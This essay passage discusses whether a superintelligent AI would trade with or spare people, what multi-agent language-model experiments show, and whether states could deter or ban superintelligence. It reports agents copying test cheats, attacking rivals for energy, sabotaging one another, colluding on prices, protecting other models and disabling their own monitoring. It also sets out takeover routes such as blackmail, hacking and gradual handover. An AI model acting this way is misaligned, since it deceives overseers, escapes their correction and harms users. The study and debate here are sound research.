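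An AI could be in Alice's position. Suppose it wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and is better than people at everything. Any chip it uses to control a repair robot can't search for primes at the same time. It might therefore offer people something for maintaining its computers, perhaps a vaccine formula that takes it almost no effort to produce. The better it gets at finding primes, the more primes it gives up by doing its own repairs. This is why Salib and Goldstein think trade could continue long after AI systems surpass people at every task.

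But Alice hires Betty in a country where she can't take Betty's house. Suppose a field feeds a worker whose labour earns an AI a profit of 10 a year, and covering the field with solar panels would earn the AI 100 a year. If the worker owns the field and the AI respects this, the AI might rent it for 60, and the worker could buy food elsewhere and live better than before. If nothing makes the AI respect the worker's ownership, it can take the field, losing the 10 but gaining the 100. Comparative advantage shows that two owners can both gain from trade, but not that the stronger one would rather trade than steal.

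Greater ability also makes theft more tempting. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the example of a person who makes 100 cat videos a day with energy that an AI could use to make 50,000. If the AI valued these videos, it would try to seize the energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success, unless it expected to lose more than it gained by trying.

Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics of comparative advantage. In the MIRI essay that compares sunlight to a billionaire's spare change, he gives an example of two countries that make hot dogs and buns. Although one country is better at making both, trade reduces its work from 26 hours to 25 and the other country's from 50 hours to 45. He objects that the calculation assumes everyone will go on existing. Europeans who reached America could have traded with the people living there, but the Europeans did not necessarily value those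 people's labour more than their land. He adds that a billionaire won't pay $77 for a cookie just because he would enjoy it that much, since he can buy one more cheaply elsewhere. A superintelligence would likewise have no reason to buy human work that a machine could do for less.

Even if AI systems respected property, people who owned nothing except their labour might not earn enough to live on. Comparative advantage guarantees only that there is some work they could usefully do, not that it will pay a living wage. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people will not be replaced as horses were, because AI systems are far from perfect substitutes for people, but it accepts that this doesn't guarantee a living wage either. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* points out that AI work may be better as well as faster. Few patients would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon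 had a higher success rate, however little the human charged.

Salib and Goldstein argue that whether trade would give an AI a reason to spare people depends on which resource it is short of. If it is short of energy, it competes with people for something they need to live, and the two concede that it would have a strong incentive to let humans "starve in the dark". But if it is short of computer chips, it can pay people in food and energy for their labor and save its chips for more valuable work. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might end its energy shortage by building fusion reactors.

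A shortage of chips could give an AI a reason to hire people, but an AI that can build fusion reactors can probably build chip factories too. It could also make simple chips for its repair robots and keep the best ones for finding primes. The shortage would therefore protect people only until the AI solved it, which it would have good reason to do. Building more chips would also take land, metal and energy that people need. An AI that somehow had enough of everything would have no need to steal from people or to hire them.

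### Beings that no longer need people

Salib and Goldstein limit their claims to AI systems of moderate power. Humans control weaker systems anyway. If a system is so powerful that it has nothing to fear or gain from people, Salib and Goldstein think humans will die whether or not they grant it rights.

Salib and Goldstein don't assume that every superintelligence would be powerful enough to ignore the losses a war could bring. To do so, it would have to win with few resources and almost no risk, and so quickly that people had no time to destroy the things it wanted. To make such a victory harder, they suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. Losing those chips might do people only modest harm, since most ordinary computing uses other hardware, but it could do an AI serious harm. However, a false alarm could set off such a system, and an AI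 that knew about it might try to disable it before attacking.

Rights could also help a moderately powerful AI grow beyond anyone's control. It could trade peacefully for years, use its earnings to become stronger, and attack once it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein reply that conflict would come sooner without rights, and that the duties they propose could keep the AI from becoming so strong. They think rights are much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, but this depends on their premise that conflict is almost certain without rights. Someone who thinks people could keep such systems under control, or refrain from building them, has much less reason to take the risk of granting rights.

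In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) tries to find the point at which trade stops protecting people. A bargain only has to leave each side better off than it would be without a deal. If an AI can take people's land when talks fail, people may accept terms that leave them worse off than before the AI existed. Mohseni therefore asks when people can end up better off than they were before AI if the AI doesn't care about them.

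Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help. People need one share of all resources to keep working and another to be as well off as before, and *m* is the larger of the two. A deal that benefits both sides exists only if

θ < 1 − *m*

If people need 5% of all resources, the AI keeps 95% and produces 95% of what it could with all of them. This arrangement benefits the AI if it could produce only 60% without people, but not if it could produce 98%. The AI's other capabilities don't affect this comparison.

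Once the AI can do without people completely, they must rely on their ability to do damage for leverage. In Mohseni's model, the share of the AI's potential output that they can destroy must then be larger than the share of resources they need to be as well off as before. That second share may be small, because better technology lets people live equally well on less. If the AI made resources a thousand times as productive in human hands, the formula implies that people would need only a thousandth of them, and a credible threat to destroy slightly more than a thousandth of the AI's output would be enough. But the AI's output would also grow, so the same damage would be a shrinking share of it. Mohseni expects that people will eventually lose this leverage, and that they will then do as well as before only if the AI cares about them. The argument assumes this without proving it in the model.

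## How today's AI agents treat one another

People who could neither punish a superintelligence nor offer it anything might still hope that it would behave decently because others expected it to. Social norms work this way among humans, mostly without police or contracts. Nobody can yet test whether they would work on a superintelligence, but researchers have put groups of language models into shared games and workplaces and recorded how the models treat each other.

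### How a norm works

Some rules, called conventions, need only shared expectations. Drivers keep to one side of the road because everyone else does, and a driver who switched sides would crash. Rules that forbid something tempting, such as pushing into a queue, also need a penalty, even if it is only a glare from strangers.

Suppose breaking a norm brings a gain *g*, others notice with probability *p*, and they respond by withdrawing approval and help worth *L*. An agent that does not value the norm for its own sake keeps to it only if

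*pL* > *g*

If the gain from breaking the norm is 10 and the loss *L* from being discovered is 100, any chance of discovery above 10% is enough to deter the agent. If the agent needs others so little that *L* is 5, it will break the norm even when discovery is certain.

A norm could therefore constrain such a superintelligence only if it needed others' approval, could be observed by them, and could not set the norm alone. An agent that could persuade everyone else, or outnumber them with its own copies, could make its conduct the accepted standard, so nobody would disapprove of it. The speed at which AI systems can change would make this easier. Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can change an AI system's behaviour in days, while cultural norms take weeks, months or years to shift.

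Somebody also has to impose the penalty, and usually has to give something up to do it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* uses a game in which each of seven agents gets 20 tokens and can put some into a pool, which grows by 60% and is then divided equally among them. If the other six put in everything, an agent ends up with about 15 more tokens by putting in nothing than by putting in everything. Agents can also join a group in which each member may spend one token to take three from another. If all six spent one token on the free rider, it would lose 18, more than it gained by free-riding, but each of the six would do better if the others did the spending.

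In the human experiment that inspired this game, people punished about 1.7 times for every reward they gave. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, contributed about as much as people did (18.7 tokens compared with 18.3) but almost never punished anyone, so its groups might have had little defence against a determined free rider. OpenAI's o1-mini, also from 2024, contributed only 5.4 tokens.

### Agreeing on a convention

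In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language models form conventions without anyone organising them. They repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if they matched or lost 50 if they didn't. An agent remembered only its last five rounds and did not know that it belonged to a group. With each of the four models tested, the whole group still settled on a single letter, and groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

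The groups had preferences that their members lacked. Agents with no memory chose about equally often between the letters Q and M, but the groups settled on M more often. Small differences in how agents reacted to particular runs of success and failure added up until the group settled on one letter.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% result came from a group of 48, where one such agent was enough. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. A superintelligence that ran many copies of itself could easily make up a quarter of a population.

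*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) adds that interaction can amplify a model's biases, create new ones or override its preferences. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly in larger groups. A developer who tests one agent alone may therefore learn little about how a thousand will behave. But agents choosing a letter had nothing to gain by going against the majority.

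### When cheating pays

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games, where a player can gain by defecting. When a game was played only once, the modern models nearly always defected. The researchers then tried several arrangements that could, in theory, make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players.

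| Arrangement | Share of the gains from full cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners, with records of past play | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 70% |
| Binding contracts with payments | 80% |

The arrangement most like a social norm, in which agents meet strangers and can see how they have behaved, did worst. Agents usually defected against partners that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. A good reputation therefore helped an agent very little. Contracts and mediators did much better, but like laws, they need something outside the game to enforce them.

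*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how bad conduct spreads, reporting 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

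Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their colleagues' work. When the record showed a cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Much of the effect came from the mark. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one cheated too. The record seems to have shown agents both that cheating was allowed and how to do it, and a rejected cheat still showed them how.

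In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without any marks of approval. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying may not be the whole explanation, because in a separate experiment agents cheated 14% of the time after seeing six honest colleagues fail, but never when the record was empty. Cheating also depended heavily on the task. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

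Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by warning others. In the networks, cheating stood at 12% after three rounds when they gave warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. Warnings worked less well once the system had accepted the cheat. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. The ranking of models may not be stable, however, as Vaid cites another team that found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

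### When there is not enough for everyone

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid where every move used energy and an agent that ran out died. The agents could eat, share, reproduce, or kill others and take their energy. Their instructions explained these rules but didn't tell them to survive. When food was plentiful, some models shared it often.

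The researchers then put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17%.

These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably went from five attacks to one. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

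Masumori and Ikegami regard the attacks as evidence of a genuine survival instinct, but another of their experiments makes this doubtful. They told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone that would soon kill any agent that entered. GPT-4o obeyed only a third of the time, as an agent with such an instinct might. Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time, although it had killed for energy in half of the earlier trials.

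Shared-resource games also force agents to choose between their own interests and the group's. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), groups of agents drew on a renewable resource that would run out if they took too much, and even the best model sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents who each needed seven fish a round shared a lake, wrote their own laws as short programs and voted on them. When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%, though this improvement could be chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the harshest version, where the lake could eventually support only four agents, lawmaking raised it only from 0% to 2.5%.

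The harshest fishery comes close to a test of toleration, because expelling a member would help the rest. Agents often proposed laws to expel a member but almost always voted them down. These rejections are weak evidence of toleration, because the votes depended heavily on what the ballot showed. Rehm took one expulsion law and varied what the voters saw. Only 8% of votes were in favour when the preview named a member who would be expelled at once, compared with 55% when the expulsion would come in a later round and the ballot did not say who would go. Two thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when explaining their votes, so most understood that the law would expel someone.

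Agents also responded more to procedural requirements than to harm. Telling voters that an expelled colleague would not survive reduced support for expulsion by 10 percentage points, while telling them that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning reduced it by 28 points. When Rehm gave the community a reserve of 100 units to share out, agents almost stopped proposing expulsions, and ten of the 40 groups kept all five members alive to the end.

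### When one agent is stronger than the rest

The agents in the fishery had equal power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) made one of four agents a "king", which saw what the other three had taken from a shared pool and could then take everything left. Whatever remained doubled each round, up to a limit. Across eleven models, the share of groups whose pool lasted all 12 rounds was 72.7% lower than among groups of equals, and 87.3% lower when the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

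Many of these kings ruined themselves along with everyone else. Groups of GPT-4o-mini earned 1,032 in total when all four were equal, or 258 each. With a king, the whole group earned only 42, so the king must have earned less than it would have as an equal. In a separate test the model always chose a sustainable amount, so it could do the arithmetic. In the runs that GPT-4o and o3 kept going to the end, the king took little at first and a large share only in the last round, as a patient ruler would if it knew when its reign would end.

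This is the closest available test of a strong agent among weak ones, but the king was strong only because the rules gave it power. It was a copy of the same model as its subjects, so it was no more intelligent.

### When agents have incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict that arose without any scarcity or formal hierarchy. Researchers told three copies of the same model to convert one program into three different languages, without telling any of them about the others. All the models tested soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

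Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs, while most runs of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a contest over which language performed best, and the losers accepted the result. One copy had privately looked for a measure that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. Despite Mythos 5's high truce rate, Anthropic concludes that willingness to cooperate does not simply grow with ability, because some of the most capable models shut the others out before making peace.

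The truces are the most hopeful result in this research, but the copies had the same training and disagreed only about a task. Their agreements often included asking a human to step in, and rival superintelligences might have nobody above them to ask. The losing copies also abandoned their users' instructions, so machines that make peace with each other may fail the people they work for. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents acted as competing sellers and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel of communication, the sellers still matched each other's prices to the penny.

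Models have also sided with one another against people. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that eight models acted to protect other models, even ones they had reason to distrust.

### How much depends on wording and training

These results fit imitation better than a fixed tendency towards toleration or aggression. Agents copied one another's letters, cheats and prices, and a single sentence could change whether they would spare or remove one another.

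| What changed | What agents did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami called the situation a game | GPT-4o attacked | 83% | 17% |
| Rehm replaced a note about self-interest with one about duty to the community | Accepted their own removal when fish were scarcest | 2.5% | 91% |
| Vaid said that code passing the tests counts as accepted | Cheated with no cheat in view | 6% | 44% |

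*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier resource games that researchers should specify the setting instead of treating cooperation as a fixed property of a model. Agents that behave alike are not necessarily imitating one another, because copies of one model in the same situation tend to have the same idea. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same moment chose the same name for their part of the project.

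Masumori and Ikegami think the models absorbed a concern for survival from human writing, which is full of people competing for resources and trying to stay alive. Vaid likewise expects models to respond to a group's approval much as people do, partly because they learn from human text. This is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because developers train their models on broadly similar text, yet GPT-4o attacked when GPT-4.1 did not, and Claude Opus 5.5 ignored cheats that most other models copied. Some of the difference probably comes from the later training that shapes a model's conduct. If so, developers have some control over how their agents treat one another. However, a future system that learned mainly by trial and error might inherit much less from human writing, including its norms.

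### Why weak agents are a poor guide to strong ones

The relationship between today's agents and the people who run them meets all three conditions under which norms can hold. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model whose conduct they dislike, and researchers can record every move. Even the agents that wrote their own laws in the fishery could do so only within limits the researcher set. Good behaviour under these conditions does little to show whether an agent values a norm for its own sake or is waiting until nobody can punish it.

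Bad behaviour is also hard to interpret, because it may come from poor reasoning. The kings that emptied their pools acted against their own interests. A more intelligent ruler would probably have avoided that mistake, perhaps by leaving its subjects enough to live on or by finding a way to do without them. The copies that sabotaged one another had mistaken conflicting instructions for hostility, which a better reasoner might not do.

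The experiments are more relevant to the period before any system outgrows human control, when large groups of agents will work under human supervision and a cheat that other agents accept could spread through thousands of them. Better experiments could put a much more capable model among weaker ones, or give a group more convincing reasons to believe nobody was watching. But researchers can safely test only how an agent uses power over other agents inside a game, not how it would use power over the researchers themselves.

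## Whether states could and would stop a superintelligence from existing

If governments stop everyone from building a superintelligence, nobody will have to find out how one would use power over people. Stopping everyone takes both ability and will, and the ability needed depends on when governments have to act. If a finished superintelligence would still be weaker than an army, a government could watch how it behaved and shut it down if necessary. If it would soon be stronger than any army, governments would have to act before it was finished, with only forecasts to go on.

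### Whether intelligence brings power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom points out that a fairly small improvement in the brain gave humans enormous power over other animals. He expects a machine far more intelligent than people to gain a similar advantage over them. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, replies that brains had grown much more than that before humans appeared, with no such effect. Elephants, for example, have far larger brains than mice but no such power over them. Davis also thinks people overrate speed, because a slow machine can do whatever a fast one can if its owner is willing to wait. That is true of proving theorems but not of conflict, where a defender who finds the hole in a network ten days after the attacker is too late to protect it.

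In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gives examples of the limits of intelligence. Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Australian soldiers with machine guns lost a campaign against emus in the 1930s because the birds scattered. Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make another microchip, because most of their capability comes from the civilisation around them.

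Among people, power seems to depend more on position than on cleverness. Generals have power because soldiers obey them, money is useful because others accept it, and few of the cleverest people govern. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to one chapter of Bostrom's book, a reader worried that a trading program could come to own a large share of the world's wealth. Another reader answered that the world would close its stock markets permanently before it allowed that.

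These examples don't all carry over to a superintelligence. Australia had little at stake in its war on emus, and thylacines fared much worse when a government paid people to kill them. Unlike someone stranded on an island, an AI system with an internet connection could order parts from existing factories if it could pay for them or deceive somebody. One reason clever people rarely rule is that each is only one person. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) imagines an AI that does research at 100 times the human pace and runs as 10,000 copies, which amounts to a million researchers. Even if all that work sped up AI development only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year.

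A being without an army could also recruit people who have one. Dictators are no stronger than their own guards, and they rule because enough people expect to do better by obeying. An AI could pay, persuade or blackmail people in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an escaped system might raise money by hacking, as North Korea has done to steal billions. They also describe how AI could gain power without seizing it. Companies and armies that let AI make their decisions outpace those that don't, so the others follow, until people can't switch the systems off without losing what they need to live. This gradual handover is the most serious answer to the objection that others hold the armies and the money, because those holders might give up control of both.

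Bostrom's claim is also narrower than Davis suggests. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* objects that Bostrom never says a superintelligence would be omnipotent. He lists six abilities that would help a machine take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He calls one of these a "superpower" only if the machine is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. A machine could outperform the best human at nearly everything and still not meet that standard.

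Hacking is the ability with the strongest evidence from 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start. In at least one real break-in, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test that summer. This evidence weakens the assumption that a program on a server can do nothing unless people cooperate, though it doesn't show that a machine could command soldiers or win loyalty.

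### Switching it off and stopping it earlier

Davis would rely on an off switch. He suggests hiding a device inside the machine, out of its reach, that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a less drastic version, a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

An off switch works only if somebody notices the danger and the switch reaches every copy of the AI. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. If an agent also copied itself to computers in several countries, its developer could not shut down every copy with a single switch. Governments could probably still shut down even a very capable AI inside one data centre if they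 acted at once, but their chances would fall with every copy that got out.

It would be much easier to stop the project that builds a superintelligence than to stop the superintelligence itself. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that building the most advanced AI systems takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. This advantage may shrink if researchers learn to build equally capable systems with far less computing power. That could bring the world closer to what a commenter on *Superintelligence 8* expected in 2014, when they thought AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because a government could hide a few researchers in a basement and move them around.

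Despite his doubts about Bostrom, Davis would accept rules that stopped AI research far short of human intelligence, in the spirit of the Asilomar guidelines, which biologists drew up for research on recombinant DNA. In 2014 he expected that such rules would not need to affect AI research for the foreseeable future. Models now match professionals at many tasks, so the rules would affect research immediately.

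### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will stop one another whether or not they agree on any rules. Suppose a government learns that a rival is close to superintelligence. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may gain military capabilities that nobody can match, perhaps including a way to find every nuclear submarine or shoot down every missile. Either outcome would be a disaster for the government, so it has reason to sabotage the project before it is finished. If all governments know this, none should dare to bid openly for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

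They set out a ladder of possible attacks, from the mildest to the most severe:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disrupting data centres or their power plants |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant |
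| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to know the other's escalation ladder, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want states to build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. Fortification would be difficult anyway. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

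The argument depends on three conditions: the rival must be able to see the project, have time to stop it, and think that stopping it is worth the risk of war. We can write the last condition as an inequality. Let *p* be the chance that the project, if left alone, succeeds and costs the rival *L*. Sabotage prevents this with probability *s*, but starts a war that costs *W* with probability *r*. Sabotage is then worthwhile when

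*s* × *p* × *L* > *r* × *W*

Suppose *L* is 100, *W* is 50, *s* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.2. The rival should attack if it thinks *p*, the project's chance of succeeding, is more than about 17%. If the developers can rebuild quickly, so that sabotage prevents success only 20% of the time, the threshold rises to 50%. The decision depends heavily on *p*, which spies would have to estimate from outside the project.

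### Whether a rival could see the project and act in time

Satellites can spot a data centre, but the same building can serve customers one week and train a dangerous model the next. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line, whereas AI development has no red line as clear. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly says that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond, and concludes that the proposal in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

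Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the proposal does contain a red line, which they call an intelligence recursion: AI systems designing their successors without human researchers, rather than helping them. They add that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But such an attack would be obvious to everyone, while a government might not know that a company's last human researchers had stopped checking the AI systems' work.

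David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time at months to years. If a government needed six weeks to detect a recursion, three to decide what to do and one to attack, it would stop a project that took a year but not one that took a month. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could agree on an earlier red line if they turned out to have too little time. An earlier line would also catch more harmless projects.

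Poor information can cause attacks as well as prevent them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, warn that a state might strike too early because its spies had misjudged a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. That is fair, but their remedy is transparency, which rivals would have to agree on. They suggest that AI inspectors could examine a data centre's code and report only whether it was building a forbidden system, so a state could prove compliance without revealing its secrets.

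### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would make a state stop. A state that carries on loses little more if a rival sabotages its project than it would by halting the project itself, and it might avoid sabotage altogether. The threat therefore deters a state only if an attack would do it more harm than giving up would.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. The threat might also push the state towards less dangerous methods, if rivals made clear that a recursion would provoke the harshest response. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would know its intentions and could consider stronger measures. With this answer, Hendrycks and Khoja largely give up the claim that nobody would dare try, although they still think that in practice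 no state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a response.

They reject some comparisons with nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Under their proposal, states would sabotage an AI project before it had harmed anyone, so it would not matter whether the sabotaged state could retaliate or even identify the saboteur. But this makes the proposal a system of preventive attacks, and the ability to retaliate was what made attacking first so unattractive in the Cold War. They concede that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

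The historical record only partly supports the idea that states would attack, because powerful states have been readier to sabotage weaker ones than to attack each other. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries built the bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues also give examples of actual sabotage, including the Stuxnet computer worm, but these concern Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

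Even if deterrence worked, it would not prevent superintelligence permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff only to delay it, and do not intend the standoff to last for decades. Deterrence may be most useful for enforcing a treaty. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium as toothless because armies want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. A treaty with inspections, backed by the threat of sabotage, would address both objections better than a promise.

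### A war over whether to build it

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis expects a different war. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicts that the question of whether to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than humans, will dominate this century's politics and divide humanity. "Cosmists" will want to build them, almost as a religious duty, and "Terrans" will oppose them because they might exterminate humanity. The Terrans will know they cannot win once the machines exist, so they will attack the Cosmists first. De Garis extrapolates the rising death tolls of major wars since Napoleon's time to the late twenty-first century and concludes that billions will die.

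He expects a first strike for a standard reason, which is that a side losing power may attack before it gets weaker. The death toll he predicts is much less convincing. A trend drawn through a few wars is weak evidence about the next one, and the largest war since 1945 has killed far fewer people than the Second World War did.

De Garis's war between Terrans and Cosmists would also require two camps that can fight each other. Governments have armies, but supporters and opponents of superintelligence mostly live under the same governments and can vote in the same elections. Some people are in both camps. By late 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were building the most capable models and also calling for limits on them. Such a war would become more plausible if one powerful state banned superintelligence and another made it a national project.

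Hendrycks and colleagues fear a war over who controls superintelligence, while de Garis's war would be over whether it should exist. Two rival governments might settle a dispute over control by building the machine together. Terrans, de Garis's term for people who oppose building it, would be just as alarmed by a joint project and might find it harder to stop.

### Why states might build it anyway

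A government that fears a rival's superintelligence may decide to build its own first. In September 2026, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he also argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Vinge expected this pressure in 1993, when he argued that the advantages of automation are too great for any ban to hold.

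How much danger a government accepts may depend on how much it fears its rival. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton said he would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control rather than fall behind. If three powers each took an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be about 27%.

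A simple game shows how governments' beliefs about this risk could change what they do. Suppose a controlled superintelligence is worth 100 to the state that builds it first and −50 to its rival, and loss of control is worth −1,000 to each. If both states build, they are equally likely to finish first, and the second project adds no risk. The table gives one state's average payoff.

| Chance of losing control | Rival stops: stop | Rival stops: build | Rival builds: stop | Rival builds: build |
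|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 45 | −98 | −26 |
| 20% | 0 | −120 | −240 | −180 |

At 5%, a state does better by building whatever its rival does, so both build and both end up worse off than if they had stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. At 20%, a state that expects its rival to stop will stop too, and builds only if it expects the rival to build. The change comes at about 9%. (If a second project brought its own risk of disaster, a state might do better to stay out even when its rival was building.)

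Evidence that superintelligence is dangerous could make a ban easier to keep. Two governments that both believed the risk was high would need little enforcement, but each would need good reason to think the other believed it too. If one government put the risk at 5% and the other put it at 20%, the first would build a superintelligence and the second would follow.

### Proposals that would prevent superintelligence

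In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, among others. It has no legal force and leaves open who would decide whether the conditions had been met.

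Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports on an American bill that would go further, banning superintelligence permanently and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Such a law could delay superintelligence considerably, because some of the leading developers are American, but it would not stop a developer in China. On the day the bill was launched, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning.

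A treaty could close the gap between countries. In 2025, MIRI researchers drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model, track AI chips and check what people used them for. It would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence, because better methods could eventually make the limits on computing power useless. Existing AI services could continue. Chips are easier to check than research because they are physical objects.

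People often compare such plans to nuclear arms control, as AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) does. The earliest nuclear plan, the Baruch Plan, is a discouraging precedent. The United States proposed in 1946 to put atomic energy under an international agency, and the Soviet Union refused. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* says the Soviets refused because they expected to be outvoted. A country behind in AI might likewise suspect that a ban would preserve the leader's advantage, unless the ban also limited what the leader already had.

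None of these proposals was binding law in early December 2026.

### What developers had agreed to

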